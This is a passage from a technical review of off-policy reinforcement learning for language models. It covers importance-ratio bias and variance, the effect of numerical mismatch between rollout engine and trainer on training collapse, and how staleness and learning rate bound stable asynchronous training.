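The exact weight for a token's score is the product of the ratios of all tokens in the response. The token's own ratio corrects the choice at its position, the ratios of earlier tokens correct the frequency of its prefix, and the ratios of later tokens correct the value of the continuation. Token-level weighting keeps only the token's own ratio, which biases the gradient. Li and colleagues derive an exact expression for this bias, with separate terms for the prefix and the continuation.

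### Bias and variance over long responses

Using the whole product solves the problem in principle, but the product can become very large or very small. If each of 8,192 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 3,600, so the response gets about 3,600 times the weight of one whose product is 1.

A response whose ratios are all above one, or all below one, is a special case. Ratios average exactly one over the engine's samples, so they cannot all be above one on every response. If each ratio were randomly 0.1% above or below one, the product for a typical response would be within about 10% of one. The product therefore depends heavily on whether the errors are in the same direction.

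Li and Liu (2025), two of the authors of *When Speed Kills Stability*, analyze the choice between the two kinds of weight as a trade-off between bias and variance. They start from a standard result on how much one gradient step improves the expected reward J. It can be written as

E[J(θ + ηĝ)] − J(θ) ≥ η g · E[ĝ] − ½ L η² E[‖ĝ‖²]

Here g is the true gradient, ĝ is the estimate from samples, and η is the learning rate. The result assumes that J is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. Bias turns E[ĝ] away from g, so the step may go in the wrong direction. Variance increases E[‖ĝ‖²], so the trainer has to take smaller steps to guarantee progress.

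For a response of T tokens, Li and Liu give these bounds:

| Weight | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| each token's own ratio | up to order T² Δ_max | much lower than with the full product |
| product of all ratios | zero | up to order (1 + χ²_max)^T |

Δ_max is the largest total variation distance at any token, where total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the two-token case it is 0.1. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the mean of the squared ratio, minus one. In the same case it is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.04.

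Li and Liu (2025) write f(y) for the reward times the score of a whole response y. The table's entry is zero because Σ_y q(y) [p_θ(y)/q(y)] f(y) = Σ_y p_θ(y) f(y), which is the true gradient.

The variance grows exponentially with response length because the squared ratios multiply across tokens. If every position resembled the two-token case, the mean squared ratio would be 1.04 for one token and 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for a response of 100 tokens, so a few responses would dominate the batch.

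The T² in the bias comes from the prefixes. At position t, each of the t − 1 earlier tokens may have shifted the distribution of prefixes by up to Δ_max. Adding these shifts over all positions gives about T²/2 times Δ_max.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a related bound with explicit constants. For rewards between 0 and 1, the actual change in expected reward differs from the change predicted by the token-level objective by at most 2T(T − 1)ε², where ε is the largest total variation between the two policies at any prefix. Unlike the gradient bias, which is linear in the gap, this error is quadratic, because the token-level objective has the correct gradient when the two policies coincide.

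For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound on the error is 1,677, although the expected reward cannot change by more than 1. The bound is loose because it assumes the prefix distribution can shift by the full ε at every token. A better estimate of that shift makes the bound grow with T^1.5 and lowers it to 35. Another version, which grows in proportion to T, gives 8.2 if the KL divergence over the whole response is only 0.01. Even this exceeds the largest possible gain, so the guarantee remains weak at this length.

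These are upper limits, and actual runs can fall well below them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, FP8 rounding produced a total error of 8.9 nats without detectable bias, but policy lag was harmful at about the same total error. Around step 12, the gap between the model trained with score centering and on-policy training began to exceed the gap between two on-policy runs. They attribute the different effects of rounding and lag to the lag's correlation with the gradient.

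### The case for token-level weights

Zheng and colleagues justify the token-level objective as an approximation to the sequence-level one. The expected reward under p_θ, rewritten for samples from q, is

J(θ) = E_q[ R(y) Π_t ρ_t ], with ρ_t = p_θ/q for token t

With each ratio written as ρ_t = 1 + δ_t, the product for two tokens is 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_1δ_2. Dropping all products of δ's leaves 1 + Σ_t δ_t. The gradient of δ_t is the gradient of ρ_t, which equals ρ_t s_t. The approximate gradient is therefore

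∇J(θ) ≈ E_q[ R(y) Σ_t ρ_t s_t ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient with each token weighted by its own ratio. By this argument, the ratio between trainer and engine belongs in the objective from the start, and a method that omits it no longer approximates the expected reward. The argument applies when a whole response gets a single reward. Zheng and colleagues exclude methods with a value model because they found reliable value models hard to train.

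The dropped terms account for the prefix problem. The gradient of δ_1δ_2 is δ_2 ρ_1 s_1 + δ_1 ρ_2 s_2, so part of the missing weight on each token comes from the error on the other. In a longer response, each token's weight is missing contributions from all the tokens before it (the prefix correction) and after it (the continuation correction).

The approximation fails when there are enough pairs of tokens for their small products to add up to a large total. A response of 8,192 tokens has about 33.6 million pairs. If every δ is 0.001, each pair's product is only one millionth, but the products add up to about 34, while the first-order terms add up to 8.2. The approximation gives a total weight of 9.2, but the actual weight is about 3,600.

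The approximation is more likely to fail for mixture-of-experts models, because a change of experts can make a δ jump. Zheng and colleagues note that weight updates, like numerical differences, can change which experts the trainer uses.

### How lag can enlarge itself

The effects described so far occur within a single update, but over many updates the bias caused by policy lag can increase the lag itself. Li and colleagues derive this feedback loop for an engine that keeps its old weights while the trainer updates its own.

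Let Δ again be the total change in the trainer's weights since it last copied them to the engine. The lag on a token, approximately Δ · s, leaves a bias b in the update, which for small changes is proportional to Δ. Li and colleagues write this as b ≈ −MΔ, where the matrix M depends on the correction in use. The bias then becomes part of the next update:

Δ_next = Δ + η(g + b) ≈ (I − ηM)Δ + ηg

The effect of M depends on the direction in which the weights have moved. If Δ lies along an eigenvector of M, M multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ, so each step multiplies Δ by 1 − ηλ before adding the new gradient. The bias pulls the weights back if λ is positive and pushes them further in the same direction if λ is negative.

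The table shows this for one direction, with a constant gradient that moves the weights by one unit per step. The numbers are made up to show the shape of the growth.

| Bias | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| constant, 10% of the gradient | 11 | 22 | 44 |
| proportional to Δ, ηλ = 0.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| proportional to Δ, ηλ = −0.1 | 16 | 57 | 443 |

A negative λ can arise from tokens with below-average advantages. Suppose training has lowered such a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, but the engine still draws it half the time. The trainer then pushes the token down twice as often as it would with fresh samples. Its probability falls further, the lag grows, and the next update is even more excessive. A token with an above-average advantage becomes more likely, but sampling from the engine's old weights draws it too rarely, so its growth slows.

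Weighting the token by its ratio, here 0.25/0.50, removes this part of the loop but not the part that comes from prefixes appearing in the wrong proportions.

### Evidence for the loop

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-0.6B by comparing score centering with truncated importance weights, which multiply each token by its ratio, capped at 2. Score centering removes the drift but leaves the effect of old sampling frequencies on the signal, so the loop should be stronger than with importance weights. As expected, the bias remaining under score centering grew almost linearly with the size of Δ and reached 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40. With importance weights, the bias stayed within the noise.

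As expected, with score centering, the mean lag at step 20 was more negative on tokens with negative advantages (−0.66 nats) than on tokens with positive advantages (−0.37 nats). With importance weights, it was about the same in both groups.

A further test used the learning rate. When Li and colleagues expand the loop to second order, starting from Δ = 0 with a mean gradient g, they get

Δ after k steps ≈ ηk g − ½(ηk)² M g

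A constant bias would add only to the linear term in ηk, so a squared term is a sign of feedback. One experiment measured how much further the weights moved with score centering than with importance weights, at two learning rates. A curve with a squared term explained 98.7% of the variation in this extra movement, against 90% for a straight line, and the squared term was positive in all six separate fits. The dependence on ηk also agrees with scaling laws for collapse under staleness.

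A constant numerical discrepancy doesn't create this loop, because its size doesn't depend on Δ. After k steps, a constant bias moves the weights by ηk times its size (second row of the table). Li and colleagues also ran an engine that was both quantized and stale. The discrepancy stayed the same size as with quantization alone, and the accumulated update was within 10% of the update in the runs with staleness alone.

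This makes drift from rounding less explosive than drift from lag, but it can still move the policy far. When Marek and Ryabinin describe the drift as compounding, they mean that the engine moves along with the trainer. The gap can stay constant while this happens, whereas Li and colleagues' loop requires the gap to grow.

The distinction holds only if the gap is constant. If the gap changes with the model's weights, as *Beyond Precision* argues, it could form its own feedback loop by distorting updates that then change the gap. In a blog version of that work, Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the gap widened as the gradient norm rose. Because a model usually has less left to learn later in training, they suggest that the norm rose because noise made up more of the update. This correlation doesn't show whether the gap or the norm drove the other.

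Li and Liu take a different view of which part is more dangerous. They consider the bias of token-level weights tolerable when it comes only from policy updates, because the algorithm can limit those with a clip, but intolerable when it comes from engine differences or expert routing. Their conclusion assumes that the clip controls the lag. In Li and colleagues' stale runs, the lag grew for 40 steps, and the corrections they compared had already dealt with most of the discrepancy's effect.

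### Where the linear approximation ends

The loop equation approximates a token's ratio, which is e raised to the power of its lag, as one plus the lag. This is accurate at a lag of −0.1 nats, where it gives 0.9 and the ratio is 0.905, but not at −1 nat, where it gives zero and the ratio is 0.37. Li and colleagues say the first-order loop ends at a lag of about this size, and the lag under score centering passed it after step 20.

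The approximation for prefixes fails much sooner because it uses the sum of the lags on all preceding tokens. In these runs, the total over a response passed 1 nat after about two steps. When the sum is −8 nats, the exact correction to a prefix's weight is almost −1, which nearly removes the prefix from the update, but the linear formula gives a correction of −8.

At step 20 with score centering, the linear formula predicted the direction of the bias moderately well, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 against at most 0.07 for noise. But it overestimated the size of the bias by a factor of 136, which grew to about 3,400 by step 40. Exact weights reduced the overestimate to a factor of 4 at step 20 and 6 at step 40, but they also lowered the cosine similarity to 0.28 at step 20 and 0.09 at step 40, the latter barely above the noise. Even the exact version left out the continuation term, so the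 remaining error doesn't all come from linearization. The linear loop is a plausible explanation for why lag could accelerate, but these errors are too large for it to predict how far a particular run will move.

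## Can engine differences alone make training collapse?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a rollout engine built to test this by removing the numerical discrepancy between rollout and training. Its log-probabilities match those of an FSDP trainer bit for bit. If a run collapses with vLLM but not with VeXact, the discrepancy is the likely cause.

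### How VeXact matches the trainer

VeXact uses the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer, and the trainer loads VeXact's kernels at startup, so both perform the same operations. The kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning they divide up a calculation the same way whatever the batch size, so the order of addition stays fixed. For the same reason, VeXact doesn't split the attention calculation for a long response into parts, though engines often do this to save time. These restrictions slow VeXact down, but the team kept other optimizations so that full training runs remained practical.

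The first experiments used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, with a single update on each batch. This avoids policy lag, so the whole mismatch comes from numerical differences between the engines. GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch, which adds lag, and its clip, which REINFORCE lacks, can hide or alter the effect of the mismatch.

The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The team trained it on math problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With vLLM, the model improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its test reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both rewards kept rising and reached 0.753 and 0.534, respectively. Training Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, was also much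 more stable with VeXact. In the vLLM runs, the gradient norm became unstable along with the reward.

The team concludes that the discrepancy alone can destabilize training. But VeXact's kernels also run in the trainer, so unless the vLLM runs used the same trainer kernels, the comparison also changed how the trainer computes gradients.

An experiment by Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, helps answer this objection. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vLLM and a Hugging Face trainer, each of which can run in two modes. Eager mode performs operations separately and often rounds each result to bf16. Compiled mode combines several operations in one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in 32 bits and round only at the end.

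| Engine mode | Trainer mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| compiled | compiled | stable |
| eager | eager | stable |
| compiled | eager | collapse |
| eager | compiled | collapse |

Training was stable when the trainer and the engine both used compiled mode and when both used eager mode, so neither mode is harmful in itself. Switching the engine from compiled to eager prevented the collapse. The trainer ran in eager mode throughout, so a change in its arithmetic can't explain that result. Both stable runs still had a small discrepancy, which shows that stability did not require an exact match.

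### Why GRPO fails with either set of old probabilities

The old probability in GRPO's ratio can be either p_old, which the trainer recomputes, or q, which the engine recorded. Using q is called bypass. The two values are identical with VeXact but differ with vLLM, so the choice matters there.

The VeXact team compared the options on Qwen3-1.7B, dividing each batch of 64 into mini-batches of 16. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and then partly recovered. It dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's own probabilities, the reward declined to about 0.4.

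Suppose the engine drew a token with probability 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.38 at the same model weights. This gap is far larger than average, but a few tokens do have one this large. The correct importance ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Recomputation replaces the engine's 0.50 with the trainer's 0.38, so on the first update after sampling the ratio is 0.38/0.38 = 1 and the token gets about 32% too much weight. Later updates change the numerator, but the weight remains too large by the same factor because the ratio never includes the engine's 0.50.

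To see how this error affects the loss, the team measured how far each token's contribution had moved since sampling, using −(ratio − 1) × advantage. A positive value for a token with a negative advantage means that the trainer now gives the token a higher probability than before, although the update should have lowered it. With recomputed probabilities, the values for positive and negative advantages separated, and tokens with negative advantages showed the larger positive shift. When the team put q in the denominator for the same tokens, the values stayed near zero. The error therefore depends on the sign of the advantage and biases the update instead of just adding noise.

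During the first 700 steps with recomputed probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence stayed close to those from the VeXact run, even though the reward was already falling. They did not reveal the problem because the team computed them from the ratio p_θ/p_old, which measures how far the trainer has moved from its own earlier distribution but not how far it is from the engine's. The estimates rose noticeably when the engine's probability q was in the denominator.

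Using the engine's probabilities also fails, even though they give the token the correct ratio of 0.76. This may be because PPO's clip handles the numerical discrepancy like an excessive policy update. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.76 has no gradient, even before the trainer has changed its weights.

The VeXact paper gives another explanation. The gradient comes from the trainer's log-probabilities, but the engine generates the next responses. An update can therefore improve the training objective through rounding errors that the engine doesn't share, without improving the responses.

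To test this, the team recalculated the log-probabilities of earlier rollouts after each update. During the first 10 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 17.3% of tokens moved against their advantage (for example, a token with a positive advantage became less likely). With VeXact, every token moved in the right direction.

This result supports the explanation but doesn't establish that it accounts for the failure. The percentage counts a tiny change in log-probability the same as a large one, and rounding alone can reverse the sign of a tiny change. The ten steps also cover only the start of training. VeXact's perfect score is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, and making one token more likely can make another less likely even when the engines match.

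### Corrections that come close to the matched run

The VeXact team also tested whether changes to the update could make vLLM perform like VeXact. Combining two corrections worked best, and the resulting reward curve closely followed VeXact's. One correction multiplies each token's term in the loss by p_old/q, capped at 2, and the other discards responses on which the trainer and the engine disagree too much.

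The capped weight fixes the error in the recomputed ratio because (p_θ/p_old) × (p_old/q) = p_θ/q. It also avoids the problem with the clip because the clip still acts only on p_θ/p_old. In the example, the token gets its correct weight of 0.76, and the clip has no effect until the trainer updates its parameters.

For deciding which responses to discard, p_old/q worked better than p_θ/q, which also includes changes in the policy itself. The choice between two KL estimators made little difference. The thresholds came from earlier work. The team argues that developers without a matched run for comparison can't tell how closely a corrected run resembles one.

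Anyone repeating the experiment will also have to interpret the rejection threshold. The paper writes the rejection score as a sum over the response's tokens, with a limit of 0.001, but the limit probably applies to the mean per token. For Qwen3-1.7B, Ke and colleagues estimated an average KL divergence of about 0.0007 per token between vLLM and their trainer, so a typical response's sum would pass the limit after two tokens.

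### Preventing collapse with a lower learning rate

*Beyond Precision* starts with a similar collapse but treats it as a problem of optimization. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 math problems, using vLLM and FSDP. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and made one update per batch, so these runs had no policy lag either.

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 4B model collapsed near step 300. The gap between the engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities for whole responses grew sharply at about the same time, and the gradient norm rose. When the team lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁷, the gap stayed small. They hypothesize that large updates lead to weights at which small numerical errors have larger effects.

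Their mathematical argument uses the same lower bound on progress that Li and Liu used to compare importance weights. When the learning rate is small, dividing it by 10 makes the expected progress from the true gradient about 10 times smaller and the penalty for noise 100 times smaller. But the main effect of bias shrinks only about tenfold, in proportion to the progress. The argument therefore explains why a lower rate helps against noise, but not why it would help against bias.

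Using a low learning rate from the start slows training unnecessarily in the early steps, when it is stable. The team wanted to lower the rate only when trouble was near. A schedule based on passes through the data would not do this, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed at roughly the same stage as a run on all of them, even though it had made about four times as many passes through its data.

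They found a better signal in response length. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The bound on the gradient's bias grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as large. This is a reason to expect more problems after the increase.

The schedule keeps the initial rate for a set interval, then halves it after each further interval until it reaches 10% of the starting value. The team recommends an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs.

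| Model | Surge | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 steps | stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 204 steps | stable, slightly better accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 250 steps | later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 100 steps | little loss of accuracy |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 steps | best accuracy |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 204 steps | accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

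The factor of 1.8 comes from the best interval for each of these two models, 204/110 ≈ 1.85 and 160/90 ≈ 1.78. The same runs can't confirm it, so it needs to be tested on other models. The results do show that timing matters, since waiting until step 250 to lower the rate was too late for the 4B model.

A lower rate could also just delay the collapse. With an interval of 204, the learning rates over the first 396 steps add up to the same total as 300 steps at the original rate. A run therefore has to remain stable well beyond step 396 to show that the schedule does more than delay the collapse. The team argues that a low rate does do more, because the run at 10⁻⁷ had a sudden surge around step 1,500 instead of following the faster run's curve at a tenth of the speed.

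### Do the two accounts conflict?

The VeXact study removed the discrepancy without lowering the learning rate, while *Beyond Precision* lowered the learning rate and kept the discrepancy.

| | Original learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary engine** | collapse in both studies | stable in *Beyond Precision* |
| **Matched engine** | stable in the VeXact study | neither study tested this |

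These results are compatible. The discrepancy may be necessary for this kind of collapse, and the learning rate may determine whether it is sufficient. The 4B model also collapsed in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, but this doesn't contradict the VeXact result because FP16 reduces the discrepancy without removing it. A direct test would fill all four cells of the table with results from one model.

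*Beyond Precision* itself contains evidence that the discrepancy contributed to the collapse. The paper tests several kinds of importance weights at the original learning rate, and truncated token-level weights prevented the collapse. These runs had no policy lag, so the weights corrected only for the numerical discrepancy. But most of the other weights only delayed the collapse, and the reward then fell further than it had without them. One of these methods ignored tokens with high ratios instead of capping their weights, and it succeeded only with the new schedule. Whether a correction works can therefore depend on how it treats tokens with extreme ratios.

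The studies are harder to reconcile on whether noise or bias causes the damage. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by starting from a method that did not make the discrepancy grow and distorting the weight of each token in the update. A 20% increase in the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the discrepancy start to grow, and larger distortions made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of these tokens had a similar effect. But multiplying each token's weight by random noise with a mean of 1 did not make the discrepancy grow abnormally.

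All these runs used the same engine and trainer, so the updates must have moved the model to weights at which the two programs disagreed more. This supports the claim in *Beyond Precision* that the discrepancy depends on the weights. It also suggests that steady bias matters more than noise for this growth in the discrepancy. Dong and colleagues propose a feedback loop between the discrepancy and the biased updates, which a lower learning rate would slow even if it did not remove the bias.

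The type of model may explain why Li and colleagues, who trained small dense models for 40 steps, found a nearly constant discrepancy. Dong and colleagues measured the discrepancy as the standard deviation of p_old/q across tokens. It rose by 88% in their mixture-of-experts model, from 0.0142 to 0.0266, but by only 2% in a dense 7B model over the same number of updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also finds far more extreme disagreements in mixture-of-experts models, largely because of routing. However, the two models that Dong and colleagues compared also had different training data, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

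### How much discrepancy does it take?

The average size of the discrepancy doesn't predict collapse well. Ke and colleagues trained four models with ordinary bf16 engines, and all four collapsed. None collapsed after they changed only how the trainer rounds intermediate results in rotary position embedding, the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. Yet for Qwen3-1.7B, this change reduced the estimated KL divergence at fixed weights by only 3.4%. Apparently a small part of the discrepancy can cause most of the harm to training, perhaps because its errors tend to point in the same direction.

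Experiments with 8-bit (FP8) rollouts gave mixed results. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 800 steps with FP8 rollouts and no correction, and training remained stable. When they also stored the engine's attention results in a 4-bit format, training collapsed within 200 steps. However, Li and colleagues found that uncorrected FP8 rollouts harmed Qwen3-0.6B within 40 steps. The model reached 26.4% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, compared with 46.5% with on-policy training.

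Marek and Ryabinin suggest that a mild mismatch also causes instability, but after more steps. They tested this by adding fixed random noise to the engine's weights. With truncated importance weights, training was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed around step 180 at a higher level and around step 40 at the highest. These results support the idea that a larger mismatch destabilizes training sooner, but they don't by themselves explain why their FP8 run lasted 800 steps when the VeXact team's bf16 run on a closely related model declined after 280. The two runs also used different data and training settings, either of which could have affected how quickly the errors accumulated.

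There is strong evidence that engine differences alone can cause collapse in particular setups, but it doesn't show how common such setups are. The VeXact team repeated their GRPO comparison with two more random seeds, another dataset and a 1B Llama model, and VeXact was more stable each time. They ran the 30B comparison with only one seed. Much of the work on small models, including that of Ke and colleagues, used a set of math problems chosen to be neither trivial nor impossible for a 1.5B model. The VeXact team plans to test programming tasks next. Multi-turn tool use, where Liu and colleagues first encountered the problem, still lacks a comparison with a matched engine.

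## How stale can rollouts be before training collapses?

Unlike the numerical discrepancy, policy lag is largely a choice. A developer can avoid it by sampling new rollouts for every update, but the trainer then has to wait for the longest response in each batch. The slides for *AReaL* (2025), a paper on an asynchronous training system, give the example of a batch in which most responses take 10 minutes but one takes two hours. A GPU that finishes after 10 minutes then sits idle for the other 110. *AReaL* reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs.

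The time saved depends on the task. In tool-use training with responses of up to 12,288 tokens, *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced GPU time from 420 to 169 hours, a factor of 2.5. Part of the gain came from needing 220 steps instead of 300, and GPU time per step fell by a factor of about 1.8. On math problems with responses of at most 2,048 tokens, the per-step factor was about 1.45.

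In an earlier paper, *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated new samples while training on old ones, and asked how much off-policy data a run can tolerate without losing performance. Of the algorithms they tested, online DPO was the most robust to off-policy data. It trains on pairs of the policy's own responses, one preferred over the other, and was more robust with larger policies.

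### How systems schedule weight updates

The simplest schedule is periodic synchronization, in which the engine copies the trainer's weights every S updates. With S = 8, staleness rises from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0, averaging 3.5.

AReaL sets an upper limit on staleness instead. According to the release post *AReaL v0 3*, a limit of 0 makes the system synchronous, and a limit of 1 lets the engine work one batch ahead. The system enforces a limit of m by restricting how many responses the engine may start. If N is the number started so far, B the batch size and i the number of updates made, it requires

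⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + m

The left side is the index, counting from zero, of the batch that will contain the Nth response if the trainer uses responses in order. With B = 512, i = 10 and m = 4, the engine can start up to 7,680 responses in total, enough for batches 0 to 14. A response it starts now will therefore reach the trainer after at most four more updates.

*PipelineRL* (2025) loads new weights while the engine is still generating, so the latest tokens in a response have little lag, but the early tokens of a long response always have a lot. The engine also reuses the attention keys and values it computed with the old weights, so the next token depends on both old and new weights. Recomputing the keys and values after each update would fix this but slow generation somewhat.

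GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in a group is complete, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finished responses become more stale while they wait. But sampling and training can overlap without causing staleness. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that does this and gives a proof that it stays strictly on-policy regardless of execution order.

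### Staleness from generation and from waiting

A response can become stale while the engine is generating it or while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) separates the two by recording which version of the weights was current when the response finished. Suppose the engine generates the first half of a response with version 10 and the second half with version 12, and the trainer uses it at version 17. When the response finishes, the first half is 2 versions old and the second half is current, so generation contributes an average staleness of 1. Waiting adds 5, for a total of 6.

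Waiting is the easier part to reduce. If the engine produces responses faster than the trainer uses them, a backlog builds up. A backlog of five batches adds about five updates of staleness to every response but doesn't speed up a trainer that is already busy.

PACE discards some of the surplus responses. If the target is 200 waiting responses and there are 250, the surplus is 20% of those waiting, so PACE aims to reject one response in five, smoothing this rate over time. Rejecting the oldest responses could bias training toward easy problems, because long responses take longer to generate and often come from harder problems. PACE therefore counts a response's waiting time in full but gives its generation time less weight if the policy has changed little on that response. To measure the change, it recomputes the probabilities of the tokens generated before a weight update and averages the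 absolute differences in log-probability.

The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, at the best checkpoint within 300 steps.

| Training | Math, Qwen3-8B | Math with tools, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE, ranking by generation only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE, ranking by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, full method | 41.3% | 47.9% |

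In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 without a filter and 28 with PACE. All the PACE variants control the backlog the same way, so the first column suggests that which responses they discard also matters. But with tools, even the weakest ranking recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### A stability limit that depends on the learning rate

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how staleness and the learning rate together determine when training fails. They used ordinary GRPO with periodic synchronization and no extra correction for staleness. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on 7,500 competition math problems, combining three synchronization intervals with four constant learning rates. The two models gave identical results. The table shows the number of updates before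 collapse.

| Interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in the table with S × η at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Doubling the interval S from 8 to 16 therefore halved the largest learning rate η that worked.

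The time of collapse depends on a second product, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. For the runs in the same row, this product at collapse is 32 × 10⁻⁶, 64 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 160 × 2 × 10⁻⁷, which all equal 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. It is the same for the other collapsed runs, whatever their interval. So although greater staleness could make a run unstable, it didn't make an unstable run collapse any sooner.

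The match is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues date a collapse to the first synchronized copy of the weights with a severe drop in reward, so each recorded time is a multiple of S. With S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the first copy after the start had already collapsed, so the collapse could have happened anywhere in the first 32 updates. The more finely timed runs narrow the range, and any shared total between about 2.9 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would fit the whole table.

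The grid is also coarse, and most settings had only one random seed. The team repeated the 3B runs at S = 32 with three seeds and recorded the same four collapse times.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of math problems, with S = 16. Training collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates. In each case, the learning rate summed over all updates came to a total of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice that of the Llama models. At 10⁻⁷, training remained stable for about 800 updates. The total at collapse therefore depends on the model or the data. This experiment can't show whether it also depends on the interval, because it used only one.

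### Why a lower learning rate may only delay failure

At S = 32, reducing the learning rate η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. The run was still unstable because S × η was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Unstable runs could improve on both training and test problems before they failed, so a developer who stopped after 300 updates might have concluded that the lower rate had prevented the collapse.

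A slightly lower learning rate did prevent collapse, at least for much longer. Song and colleagues trained the 3B model at S = 32 with four rates from 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁸. If these runs had been on the same path to collapse, the run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ would have failed after about 400 updates and the run at 5 × 10⁻⁸ after about 640. All four lasted about 1,400 updates. This narrows the limit for S × η to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for this model and interval.

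In the proposed explanation for both patterns, staleness biases each update. The bias is at most proportional to the learning rate times the current staleness, so it can grow after each synchronization and returns to zero at the next. If the bias pushes the weights further in the direction they have recently moved, and that direction persists across synchronizations, the bias can sustain the kind of feedback loop described earlier.

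Write s for how consistently the updates point in one direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the model, each cycle changes it to

s_next = Φ(γs)

The gain γ is proportional to the learning rate times the average staleness, and Φ is a curve that levels off at 1. The paper gives Φ(r) = r/√(1 + r²) as an example. With γ = 0.5, s falls by at least half in every cycle and the drift dies out. With γ = 2, s can settle at 0.87 and the drift continues. The threshold between these outcomes is γ = 1, which sets a fixed limit on the learning rate times the average staleness.

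The optimizer, AdamW, explains why the time to collapse might not depend on the interval. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so how far the weights move depends mainly on the learning rate and on how consistent the updates are. Once s is close to 1, the weights drift a nearly constant distance per unit of learning rate. If training fails at a certain distance from the starting weights, it fails when the sum of the learning rates over all steps reaches a certain value.

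The example curve doesn't quite fit the measurements. At S = 32, the run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ was stable, so the run at 10⁻⁷ was at most 25% above the threshold. That gives s of at most 0.6, compared with about 0.9 at twice the learning rate. The slower run should therefore have reached a total at least 1.5 times as large before collapsing, but the recorded times allow a factor of at most 1.25. Song and colleagues present the curve only as an illustration, and a steeper one could fit better.

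Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the total is the same at every staleness. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a staleness of 8, 16 or 32 and kept all other settings the same. The runs collapsed near steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, but with a shared total they should all have collapsed at the same step. The model could still fit these results if the less stale runs had not reached full drift speed, but the experiment didn't test this.

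### M2PO limits the spread of the ratios

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) aim to train on much older data. Runs without any limit on the importance ratios improve at first and later collapse, which is what the title refers to. PPO's clip limits the ratios, but with very stale data it cuts off the gradient of too many useful tokens.

Their method, M2PO, limits an average over the batch instead of each token's ratio. Ma (2025), in *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, gives the quantity as

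M₂ = mean over tokens of (log(p_θ/q))²

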